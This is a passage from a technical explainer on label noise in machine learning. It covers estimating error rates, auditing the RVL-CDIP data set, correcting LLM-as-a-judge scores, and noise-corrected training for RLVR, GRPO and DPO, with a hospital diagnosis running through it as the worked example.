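| 100 | 95% | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The bias is J times the share of accepted patients who are healthy. In their experiments, de Juan and colleagues set the minimum at 1% of the second half, which would be 100 patients here.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in the estimated row is no more than

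C × (R + ε) + √(2 ln(K / δ) / m).

The first part is the bias from accepting cases that do not belong to the class. R is the smallest share of such cases that any rule could accept while meeting the required minimum, and ε is how far the actual rule falls short of the best one. K is the number of classes. When K is 2, C is 2 / J, so the bias can be larger when the labels are poor. The second part is sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of m, the number of accepted cases.

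For the 100 patients in the table, with ε = 0 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.18 + 0.27 = 0.45, far above the errors in the table. This version also assumes that separate data determined the cut-off. When the same half supplies both the cut-off and the counts, as in the steps above, the constants are much larger and the sampling term alone is about 13, which makes the limit uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. The theorem shows how the error falls as data grow, but a designer can't use it as a margin of error for a data set of this size.

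In tests on letters and handwritten digits, the method's error kept falling as the amount of data grew, about as fast as the error of an estimator that started from the true matrix. The anchor-point estimator stopped improving. Letters and digits are mostly easy to tell apart, though, so the data probably contained many near-certain cases. De Juan and colleagues acknowledge that rare classes may cause problems and that the method needs a separate model for every class.

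If there are no anchor points, R does not approach zero however few cases the rule accepts, so some bias remains. Suppose the hospital's features never make illness more than 90% certain. The observed probability then never exceeds 0.545, and the estimate of b approaches 0.455 instead of 0.40. The bias is much larger for purchases, because even the keenest shoppers may well not buy. With two classes and class-dependent noise, a lack of anchor points always makes the estimated error rates too high, so the estimates are still upper limits, apart from sampling error.

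### Confident learning

Confident learning, a method from 2021, is designed to find individual labels that are wrong. A model trained on the observed labels predicts class probabilities for cases outside its training data. The method then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average predicted probability of that class among the cases labelled with it. If a case has one label but its predicted probability for another class is above that class's threshold, the method counts it as a probable member of the other class. The counts for all pairs of classes then give an estimate of the transition matrix.

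Take the hospital with 1,000 files, where 40 sick patients have negative diagnoses and 45 healthy ones have positive diagnoses. Suppose the features reveal the disease perfectly, and the model has learned that files like those of the sick are positive 60% of the time and files like those of the healthy 5% of the time. The average over the 105 positive files is

(60 × 0.60 + 45 × 0.05) / 105 = 0.36.

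The 40 missed patients are at 0.60, above this threshold, so the method flags them. The threshold for a negative diagnosis is 0.93, and the 45 healthy patients with positive files are at 0.95, so the method flags them too. It finds all 85 errors and flags no correct labels.

This works because the model can tell sick patients from healthy ones, and sick patients still get positive diagnoses far more often than healthy ones do. If some recognisable kind of sick patient nearly always gets a negative diagnosis, the model learns to predict that diagnosis and does not identify it as a likely error.

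### An audit of 400,000 documents

RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from litigation against US tobacco companies and is the standard test for software that sorts documents into types. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) report a check of every page. The original release did not define its 16 categories, so they wrote criteria for each and revised them as difficult cases came up. Over about two years, seven student volunteers worked through batches of 1,000 pages from a single category and marked whether each page met the criteria. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure", and a sample of the "yes" answers.

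About 10.5% of the labels were found to be wrong. Of all the pages, 5.2% fitted none of the categories, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted more than one. Another 1% remained unresolved. The error rate was 31% for letters, 17% for budgets, 6% for memos and 1.5% for résumés.

The errors also had a consistent direction. Of the 3,878 "letters" that the reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos, but only 92 "memos" were letters. Some pages contain only a notice that the image is not available online, and most of these are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every such page in the test set as an advertisement, including 11 with other labels. The best published accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, which a model can reach only by reproducing most of the wrong labels.

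Larson and Leach ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages with eleven models. Depending on the model, it estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, whereas the reviewers had found 11.8%, counting unresolved pages as errors. It identified between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong labels. The most accurate model gave the lowest estimate and identified the fewest errors, probably because it had learned the collection's mistaken conventions best.

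Confident learning did hardly any better on pages for which a correct category existed, where it caught 11% to 26% of the errors. Its low detection rate is therefore not mainly due to pages that fit no category, which it arguably can't be expected to find. It is still useful for deciding which labels to recheck. Between 40% and 57% of the pages it flagged had wrong labels, so a flagged page was three to five times as likely to be mislabelled as a random one.

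The audit's figures depend on how the reviewers separated the categories. Larson and Leach say that the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear, and the reviewers' agreement on a sample of 1,500 pages was substantial but not complete (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The volunteers also knew the existing label, which may have made them more likely to accept it. A different team might well find a rate other than 31% for letters, but that rate would have to be very different to bring the total down to the estimates from confident learning.

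In an earlier study, Larson and colleagues examined 1,000 training pages from each category, 4% of the collection, and estimated that 9.8% of labels were either wrong or only one of several valid labels. The full review of the training pages, which took much more work, found a similar rate of 10.45%.

### Checking a small sample

A checked sample can supply a and b. The formula that turns an observed probability into a true one then corrects the share of positives in the unchecked files:

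true rate = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − b).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. For the hospital's 1,000 files, it gives (0.105 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 0.10, the correct disease rate.

In practice the hospital has to estimate a and b. Suppose it gives a definitive test to another 200 patients, chosen at random, whose files it also has. About 20 are ill, and 8 of those have negative files, so b is 0.40. Of the 180 healthy patients, 9 have positive files, so a is 0.05. The standard errors are 0.11 for b and 0.016 for a. If θ is the true rate and V stands for the variance of each estimate, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

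(V_observed + (1 − θ)² × V_a + θ² × V_b) / J².

If the hospital knew a and b exactly, the 95% interval would run from 6.5% to 13.5%. With the estimated rates, it runs from 2.6% to 17.4%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the large-sample distribution of the estimate when the checked and unchecked cases are independent and J is not zero.

The hospital would have got a better estimate by ignoring the 1,000 files. Of the 200 tested patients, 10% were ill, and the interval around that figure is only 5.8% to 14.2%. The Rogan-Gladen formula uses those patients to estimate a and b but does not use the share who were ill.

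Prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, starts with the checked patients' own disease rate and uses the other files to adjust it:

true rate = rate in checked sample + λ × (observed rate in other files − observed rate in checked sample).

Suppose that by chance 12% of the checked patients are ill and 12.5% have positive files, while only 10.5% of the other files are positive, so the checked sample probably contains too many ill patients. With λ = 0.44, the estimate falls from 12% to 11.1%. The original method set λ to 1, while PPI++, a refinement from 2024, uses the value that gives the smallest variance. The table compares the methods for the hospital.

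| Method | Margin of error (95%), percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, a and b known exactly | 3.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, a and b from the 200 patients | 7.4 |
| The 200 checked patients alone | 4.2 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 4.5 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.44 | 3.6 |

With λ = 1, the poor diagnoses add more variation than they remove. Even with the best λ and unlimited files, the margin would still be 3.5 points. So a thousand noisy labels help little once the hospital has 200 reliable ones, though they would help more if the diagnoses were better.

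Prediction-powered inference does not need to assume that errors depend only on the true class, because a random sample reflects whatever errors the files contain. The Rogan-Gladen formula needs a and b to be the same in the checked and unchecked cases. Suppose the two clinics that miss 60% and 10% of their sick patients each treat half of the sick when the hospital does its checks, so the overall b is 0.35. If the first clinic later treats 80% of the sick, b rises to 0.50. With a at 0.05, a true disease rate of 10% then produces 9.5% positive files, and the formula with the old b estimates the disease rate at 7.5%.

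### Measuring with AI judges

AI developers now use both methods to correct scores from language models that act as judges. They usually want to estimate the share of a system's answers that are correct, and they use the judge's verdicts as the observed labels.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen formula, adds a confidence interval, and proposes a way to divide the checks between true positives and true negatives. In the hospital example, an error of one percentage point in *a* changes the corrected rate by 1.6 points, while the same error in *b* changes it by 0.2 points, so the hospital should use most of its checks on healthy patients.

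According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the formula's main advantage is that a team can check a judge once and reuse the rates for several systems, if the judge makes errors at the same rate on all of them. PPI++ needs checked answers from each system. The paper also warns that the formula becomes unstable when J is small. The formula divides by J, so when J is 0.1, any error in the observed rate is multiplied by ten.

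The formula can also fail when one of the classes is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to find similar pairs of items in different reviewers' reports on scientific papers. In a checked sample, the judge was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 others, a false positive rate of 3.2%. If the judge marked 5% of all pairs as similar, the formula would give a true share of about 2%. But with only three mistakes in 94, the false positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 5%. To account for this uncertainty, the researchers recalculated each estimate 10,000 times with randomly redrawn papers and error rates. They still had to assume that the error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

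*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used even fewer checks when it measured how often AI systems recommended items that were not in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the checked sample contained only three such items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The researchers kept the uncorrected rates as their main result.

Comparisons need still more checks, because the rates on both sides are uncertain. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected difference between two test conditions had an interval from −0.146 to +0.197, so the data did not show which condition had the higher rate. The correction used error rates from a separate audit of 288 rows. The paper notes that a larger audit would narrow the interval but would not show that the same error rates hold for the 300 items of interest.

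Most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that earlier answers do not influence which cases people check. A team that ranks chatbots may break this assumption by collecting more votes on pairs that look evenly matched. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier votes determine the next pair.

### Rechecking rejected answers during training

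In RLVR, the verifier's error rates can change as the policy learns to write different answers, so a single check before training may not be enough. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, estimate b continuously. A rule-based checker marks every answer, and a small language model called TinyV rechecks a random 10% of those it rejects. If F is the number of verdicts that TinyV overturns divided by the share it rechecks, then

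b = F / (F + number of accepted answers).

Suppose the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 answers. TinyV rechecks 70 of the 700 rejected answers and overturns 10 verdicts. Scaling up to all 700 gives F = 100, so b = 100 / (300 + 100) = 0.25. With only 10 overturned verdicts, chance would often move the estimate to 0.19 or 0.30, so the system keeps a running average in which each new estimate has a weight of 10%.

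As with the hospital's files, the share of negative verdicts that are wrong is not the same as b. Cai and colleagues cite a finding that 38% of the answers a rule-based checker marked incorrect were correct. If such a checker rejected 700 of 1,000 answers, b would be 0.47, but it would be 0.14 if the checker rejected 300.

The method assumes that the rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV's verdicts are right. The second assumption is risky when most answers are wrong. Suppose the checker accepts 50 of 1,000 answers, and 17 of the 950 it rejects are correct, so the true b is 0.25. If TinyV overturns those 17 rejections but also passes 5% of the 933 wrong answers, F is about 64 and the estimate of b is 0.56.

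Something like this may have happened in one of the paper's training runs. TinyV rechecked 9.3% of all answers and overturned 27% of the verdicts it rechecked. If the recheck share was the usual 10%, the rule-based checker had rejected about 93% of answers, and the formula gives a b of about 0.78. A checker could be that bad, but TinyV may also have passed many wrong answers. Cai and colleagues found that policies trained directly on a language model's verdicts did worse on average than policies trained on rule-based verdicts, which also suggests that language models' verdicts are often wrong.

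### When the checkers make mistakes

A hospital without a definitive test might ask a second doctor to examine the 200 patients. Suppose this doctor misses 20% of the sick and wrongly diagnoses 2% of the healthy, independently of the first diagnosis. If the hospital treats the second doctor's diagnoses as the truth, its estimates will average 0.50 for b and 0.062 for a, so its files will look less accurate than they are. With those rates, the formula gives a disease rate of 9.8%, which is the share of patients the second doctor would diagnose as ill.

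When the checked cases are a random sample, both the Rogan-Gladen formula and prediction-powered inference estimate what the checkers would have recorded if they had examined every case. If 10% of patients have the disease and the checkers miss 40% of those cases but make no other mistakes, the corrected disease rate will be 6%, however many patients they examine.

Shared errors make the estimated error rates too low. If a second doctor reads the file first and always agrees with it, a and b will appear to be zero. In the study of AI recommenders, people checking the judge could see its verdict on the form they filled in. The researchers tested whether this had influenced the answers, but their test had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect.

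Checkers should therefore work without seeing the label under test. A designer can also have two or three people check each sampled case independently and estimate their error rates from how often they agree, as Dawid and Skene did. This takes much less work for 200 cases than for a whole data set. When the true outcome is known only later, as with purchases or loan defaults, the designer can wait for the final outcomes of a few hundred cases and check the labels against them, without relying on anyone's judgement.

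It also helps to calculate how many of the checkers' answers would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* did this for labels from a language model. Changing 7 of 600 labels was enough to reduce one measured difference to zero, while another would have needed 50 changes.

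## Correcting the training for known error rates

Once a hospital has checked some of its files and estimated that a = 0.05 and b = 0.40, it can train a model on the uncorrected diagnoses and then convert each prediction using (observed probability − a) / J. This works only if the model learns the observed probabilities accurately. A simple model may be able to represent true probabilities that run from 0 to 1 but not observed ones that level off at 0.60. Reinforcement learning produces a policy rather than predicted probabilities, so this conversion doesn't apply. For these reasons, designers often build the error rates into the training itself.

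Developers who know the error rates in their labels can correct the training in two standard ways. Backward correction, which Natarajan and colleagues introduced for two classes, changes the loss. Forward correction changes the predictions before the loss compares them with the labels. In 2017, Giorgio Patrini and colleagues set out both corrections for neural networks with any number of classes.

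### Changing the loss

Let L1 be the loss for a prediction if the label is positive, and L0 the loss for the same prediction if the label is negative. Backward correction replaces them with two other numbers, C1 and C0, chosen so that the average over labelling errors equals the loss with the true label:

(1 − b) × C1 + b × C0 = L1

a × C1 + (1 − a) × C0 = L0.

The first line describes a true positive, which gets a positive label with probability 1 − b, and the second describes a true negative. Solving the pair gives

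C1 = [(1 − a) × L1 − b × L0] / J

C0 = [(1 − b) × L0 − a × L1] / J.

With more classes, the same step multiplies the list of losses by the inverse of the transition matrix.

At the hospital, C1 is 1.73 × L1 − 0.73 × L0, so each file labelled positive counts as 1.73 positives and −0.73 negatives. Each file labelled negative counts as 1.09 negatives and −0.09 positives. Over the 1,000 files, the positives add up to 105 × 1.73 − 895 × 0.09. With unrounded weights, this equals 100, the true number of positives.

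Because L0 has a negative weight, the corrected loss has no lower limit. If a flexible network memorises one positive file and pushes its prediction towards 1, L0 grows without limit and the corrected loss for that file keeps falling. EasyLLP's negative labels caused the same problem.

### Changing the predictions

Forward correction keeps the ordinary loss but converts the model's prediction f into the probability of a positive label,

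a + J × f,

and compares that with the label. With enough data, the loss is lowest when this converted prediction matches the observed probability, which happens when f equals the true probability. A prediction of 0.90 becomes 0.545 at the hospital. A negative file then costs 0.79 instead of 2.30, so the model pays much less for contradicting a label that is often wrong.

The table shows how strongly one file pushes the model's log-odds, the logarithm of f / (1 − f), up or down.

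| Prediction | Label | Uncorrected | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | positive | +0.99 | +1.72 | +0.10 |
| 50% | positive | +0.50 | +1.23 | +0.42 |
| 50% | negative | −0.50 | −0.59 | −0.20 |
| 90% | negative | −0.90 | −0.99 | −0.11 |

The forward push equals the probability that the patient is ill, given both the prediction and the label, minus the prediction. If the model gives a patient a 1% chance of illness and the file is positive, the chance rises only to 11%, because most positive files for such patients are mistakes. Backward correction weights the label without regard to the prediction, so it makes large moves that cancel only on average, and its estimates vary more from sample to sample. But with forward correction, a model that is confidently wrong about some patients learns slowly from the labels that contradict it.

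### When the rates are wrong

With plenty of data and a flexible model, both corrections lead to the same predicted probability if they use the same estimated error rates and the result lies between 0 and 1. The hospital's estimate of b, from its check of 200 patients, has a standard error of 0.11. A patient whose true probability is 0.70 has an observed probability of 0.435. For this patient, the model would predict 0.58 if the hospital's estimate of b were 0.29, and 0.88 if it were 0.51.

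Overestimating b can also produce impossible results. If a patient's true probability is 0.90, an estimate of 0.51 for b implies a probability of 1.13. Forward correction limits the prediction to 1. Backward correction gives L0 a negative average weight, so the loss has no minimum and the model's predictions keep growing more extreme, even with unlimited data.

### Corrected rewards

Cai and colleagues carry both corrections over to RLVR. The backward version turns each verdict into

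corrected reward = (reward − a) / (1 − a − b).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted response gets a reward of 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A right answer is accepted 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong answer is accepted 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.

The forward version needs only b. It multiplies the update for an accepted response by b and the update for a rejected one by b − 1, which here are 0.2 and −0.8. The average multiplier is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J, for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which makes right ones more likely because the probabilities sum to 1. Cai and colleagues prove that the average update is J times the update that true rewards would give.

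Uncorrected rewards also give an average update in the right direction. Under class-dependent noise, they average a for wrong answers and a + J for right ones, so the average update is J times the right size. The forward weights give the same average update, because they equal the reward minus a constant, 1 − b, and adding a constant to every reward leaves the average update unchanged. The smaller size matters mainly because training also includes a KL penalty, which holds the policy close to its starting point and does not shrink with J. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, a designer could get much the same effect as a correction by lowering the penalty. Any further advantage of the corrections must therefore come mostly from how they behave in small groups of responses.

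### Why group normalisation cancels the correction

If the verifier accepts two of eight responses, the corrected rewards average 0.21 and have a standard deviation of 0.62. Under GRPO, an accepted response scores (1.29 − 0.21) / 0.62 = 1.73, the same as without the correction. The correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO cancels both changes by subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation.

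Cai and colleagues therefore drop the division. Their backward version subtracts the average of the other responses in the group, and their forward version subtracts nothing. For a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the multipliers are:

| Accepted in a group of eight | Response | Ordinary GRPO | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | accepted | +1.73 | +1.22 | +0.20 |
| Two | rejected | −0.58 | −0.41 | −0.80 |
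| None | rejected | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| All | accepted | 0 | 0 | +0.20 |

The forward version learns from groups that GRPO ignores, and learns mostly from rejections. This is a large change to the training method, separate from any correction for noise.

### Tests with imperfect verifiers

When Cai and colleagues flipped verdicts at random with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, both corrections brought average results close to those of training on true rewards. They then tested the corrections with rates up to 0.1 too high or too low. The forward version hardly changed, because a wrong b only changes the constant that the method subtracts. The backward version still worked with underestimates but got worse with overestimates, which the researchers attribute to the small denominator.

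The experiments with natural errors used the rule-based checker with TinyV's rechecks. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over six problem sets.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based rewards | Rechecks only | Rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
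| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points to the results of rule-based rewards. But two of the four models solved slightly more problems at least once in eight attempts when trained without it (42.6% against 42.4%, and 27.7% against 26.8%). The uncorrected runs used ordinary GRPO, while the corrected runs dropped its group normalisation, so some of the gain at the first attempt may come from that change. A run without group normalisation that used an arbitrary constant in place of 1 − b would separate the two effects.

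In a third test, the false negative rate depended on the format of the answer, at 5% for safe formats and 45% for risky ones, such as decimals. The false positive rate was 20% throughout. Uncorrected training left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B worse than before, at 17.6%, while the backward correction reached 31.2% and the forward correction 31.9%. Neither method removes all of the bias, because the noise is case-dependent. But this noise is fairly benign, because a right answer in a risky format still passes 55% of the time, against 20% for a wrong answer in any format, so the policy mainly learns to use safe formats. Cai and colleagues show that the remaining bias depends on how closely the errors follow features that the policy can control. A verifier that accepts any response with a certain opening phrase would be a much harder test.

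### Restoring the true spread of rewards

El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, keep GRPO's division but replace the standard deviation. Noise makes the observed rewards more spread out than the true ones, especially on prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, an ordinary GRPO update is 70% of its proper size on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, and only 36% on one it solves 5% of the time. The method recovers the true variance by subtracting the part that the errors add:

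true variance = variance of corrected rewards − [p × b(1 − b) + (1 − p) × a(1 − a)] / J²,

where p is the average corrected reward, an estimate of the share of right answers. Unlike a simple rescaling, this changes how much each prompt counts, so normalisation does not cancel it. The estimate is unreliable in small groups, though. If the verifier accepts one response in eight, it comes to −0.09, which cannot be a variance.

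In a test on GSM8K with those rates, the small model Qwen3-0.6B scored 78.4% when trained with true rewards and 75.7% with uncorrected ones. Correcting the rewards alone gave 75.4%, and adding the variance estimate gave 77.9%. Correcting the rewards alone is mathematically almost identical to leaving them uncorrected, so the 0.3-point difference between those two results shows roughly how much scores can vary by chance.

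Most of the experiments instead use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation. When all prompts share one pair of error rates, the subtraction cancels *a*, and the correction only multiplies every update by 1 / *J*.

| a | b | 1 / J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
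| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 74.3 | | 65.7 | |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.4 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 3.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

The Llama model did better with corrected noisy rewards than with true ones at the three lowest noise levels, but much worse at the two highest. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation when noise is light. A simpler explanation is that moderately larger updates suited this model. If so, multiplying the true rewards by 1.4 would also have helped.

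They also used existing reward models as verifiers and estimated their error rates from a sample with known answers. On GSM8K, the correction added 2.3 points for the Qwen model with either reward model, and 4.5 and 6.7 points for the Llama model. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong solutions, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points, and the second is too small to treat as an improvement.

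### Flipped comparisons

DPO, which trains a policy directly on human comparisons, takes as a reply's reward how much more likely the policy is to write it than the starting model was, on a logarithmic scale. Let f be the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula then gives to the recorded choice. The ordinary loss is −ln f. If each choice flips with probability ε, then a = b = ε and J = 1 − 2ε, and backward correction gives

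[−(1 − ε) × ln f + ε × ln(1 − f)] / (1 − 2ε).

This is the loss of robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024. An earlier variant from 2023, conservative DPO, uses label smoothing, which treats each recorded choice as 1 − ε of a vote for the chosen reply and ε of a vote for the other. Forward correction instead gives

−ln[(1 − ε) × f + ε × (1 − f)].

The table shows how strongly one comparison pushes the two rewards apart when ε is 0.2.

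| Probability given to the recorded choice | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO (backward) | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |

Label smoothing adds to the effect of flipped labels instead of undoing it. Where flips have reduced a 75% preference for A to 65%, label smoothing lowers the model's preference further, to 59%, while the other two corrections return it to 75%. But under robust DPO, each vote pushes the model toward the chosen answer with a strength of at least 0.33, however sure the model already is. Only votes for the other answer can offset this push, and most pairs have only one vote, so a flexible model can keep widening the gap between the two answers.

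### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the forward loss with a separate flip probability for each pair. A logistic regression predicts that probability from the lengths of the replies, how likely the policy is to produce them, and the policy's implied rewards. After a warm-up, training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy. If the estimated flip probability for a pair exceeds one half, the policy learns to prefer the reply that the annotator rejected.

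Flip rates that vary freely cannot be estimated from the labels, but a regression on a few features limits how they can vary. The paper's two guarantees still depend on each other. The policy converges to the right preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and the regression converges to the right flip probabilities if the policy's preferences are correct. The method therefore has to get close enough to the right values during the warm-up for both to improve.

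For the main tests, the researchers added flips to the pairs that a randomly generated logistic model scored highest. They then let the method use only the length features, to create some mismatch. With a small model, Pythia-1B, on the UltraFeedback data set, the percentage of clean test pairs ranked correctly was:

| Share flipped | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | Xu and colleagues |
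|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | 67.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| 10% | 61.8 | 62.6 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, Robust DPO's assumption of random flips was badly wrong, and it did worse than ordinary DPO. The models' replies differed much less. At the same 40%, an AI judge preferred the new method's replies to the starting model's 69.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for ordinary DPO. With the original labels, the new method brought no gain (66.9% against 67.0%). On the larger Llama-3.1-8B with 40% flipped, the gap was wider, at 68.5% against 56.1%.

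The simulated flips suited the method because they came from a logistic model that shared features with the method's own regression. A real preference for long replies would not suit it, because the regression uses the size of the difference in length but not which reply the annotator chose. It therefore gives the same flip probability whether the annotator chose the longer reply or the shorter one. If annotators favour length, they are wrong more often when they choose the longer reply, and the regression cannot represent that with these features.

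### When uncorrected training is accurate enough

If flips are random and the policy only has to rank replies, correction may be unnecessary. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse DPO and two related losses without any correction, after a limited number of training steps. They assume that the model's internal representations of prompts form two clusters, one for each preferred response. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the share of new pairs ranked wrongly stays close to zero for any flip rate up to

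1/2 − (a term proportional to √(ln N / N)),

where N is the number of comparisons. If they are not, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1 / (1 − 2ε)², the familiar 1 / J². Going from 10% to 40% flips then requires about 16 times as many.

Im and Li tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on statements about particular behaviours. The clusters were 18.3 units apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions". As the flip rate rose, accuracy held up longer on the first behaviour, while on the second it soon began to fall almost linearly towards 50%. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the clusters better and was more robust to flips, and a smaller model did worse on both. A team could therefore measure the separation before deciding whether to correct for flips. However, the analysis covers only the order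 of replies, and random flips shrink reward differences even when the order is right. It also doesn't cover annotators who share a bias.

### Methods that need no error rates

Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. Many methods therefore treat cases with a high loss early in training as suspect and train only on the rest. At the hospital, if the features reveal the disease perfectly and the model has learned the observed probabilities, the mislabelled files have the highest losses, at 3.0 for healthy patients with positive files and 0.92 for sick patients with negative ones. Correctly labelled files have a loss of 0.51 for sick patients and 0.05 for healthy ones, so dropping the 85 files with the highest loss removes exactly the 85 errors.

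The same rule fails at the clinic that misses 60% of its sick patients. The model learns to predict negative files for sick patients there, so a sick patient with a correct positive file has a loss of 0.92, while one with a wrong negative file has a loss of 0.51. Keeping the low-loss examples would therefore discard the correct labels first. Systematic errors often have a low loss because the model can learn them like any other pattern.

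In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that in RLVR, GRPO's loss is often small when a policy's responses to a problem are all right or all wrong, so selecting low-loss problems leaves little to learn from. They also distinguish two kinds of wrong answer key. An inactive one is an answer the policy never gives, so every response scores zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. An active one matches a mistake the policy does make, so training rewards that mistake.

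Their own method, Online Label Refinement (OLR), replaces a suspect answer key with the policy's most common answer, but only if that answer's share of responses has been rising and it has been the most common answer in more earlier rounds than any other. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics test sets for Qwen3-4B-Base, which started at 24.8% and was trained on 800 problems, half of them with wrong keys.

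| Method | Inactive errors | Active errors |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected GRPO | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| Random selection of problems | 38.0 | 34.8 |
| Low-loss selection | 36.6 | 18.1 |
| Majority answer for every problem, no keys | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| OLR | 44.9 | 41.9 |

When the errors were active, low-loss selection left the model worse than it was before training. OLR worked because the policy often found the right answer even when the key was wrong, helped by what it had learned from other problems. In the run with active errors, more than 90% of the majority answers that OLR selected were right. OLR beat uncorrected training by 5.8 points with 10% active errors, 1.7 points with 30% and 6.4 points with 50%, an irregular pattern that is probably due in part to chance. With 90% active errors, the final accuracy was 25.1%, no real improvement on the untrained model.

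OLR may reinforce the policy's own mistakes. Suppose the policy answers a problem correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. Sampling more responses then makes the majority vote more likely to pick the wrong answer. A correct answer key gives some protection, because training penalises the wrong answer and its share of responses should fall. But if that share rises anyway, perhaps because the policy learns a faulty method from other problems, OLR replaces the correct key with the wrong answer, and training starts to reward it. If the key already contains the same mistake, OLR leaves it in place.

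### Correcting or relabelling

Correction removes bias but does not restore lost information. By the 1 / J² rule, 1,000 noisy cases with J = 0.55 are worth about 300 accurate ones, even with a perfect correction. Replacing a noisy label with an accurate one adds about 0.70 of an accurate case, while collecting another noisy case adds 0.30. Relabelling is therefore the better use of money if an accurate label costs less than about 2.3 times as much as a new noisy case. This limit rises to 24 times for J = 0.2 and falls to about a quarter of the cost of a new noisy case for J = 0.9.

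The comparison also depends on which relabeller is used. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in two runs and made about 8,000 calls to TinyV in each. In one run, they used the calls only to overturn rejections, and the model solved 30.1% of problems, less than the 31.6% it solved without any rechecks. In the other, they also used the calls to estimate b for the forward correction, and the model solved 33.7%. These results favour correction, but TinyV is a small model that may have passed many wrong answers, and the corrected run also dropped group normalisation.

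In Yang and colleagues' experiments with inactive errors, reducing the share of wrong keys among the 800 problems from 50% to 10% raised accuracy from 36.1% to 44.5%. To achieve this by relabelling, a team that did not know which keys were wrong would have to check about 640 of them accurately. Using 4,000 problems with half the keys still wrong raised accuracy only to 40.5%. With active errors, the two gains were smaller and about equal. Accuracy rose from 35.5% to 38.2% with fewer wrong keys and to 37.8% with more problems.

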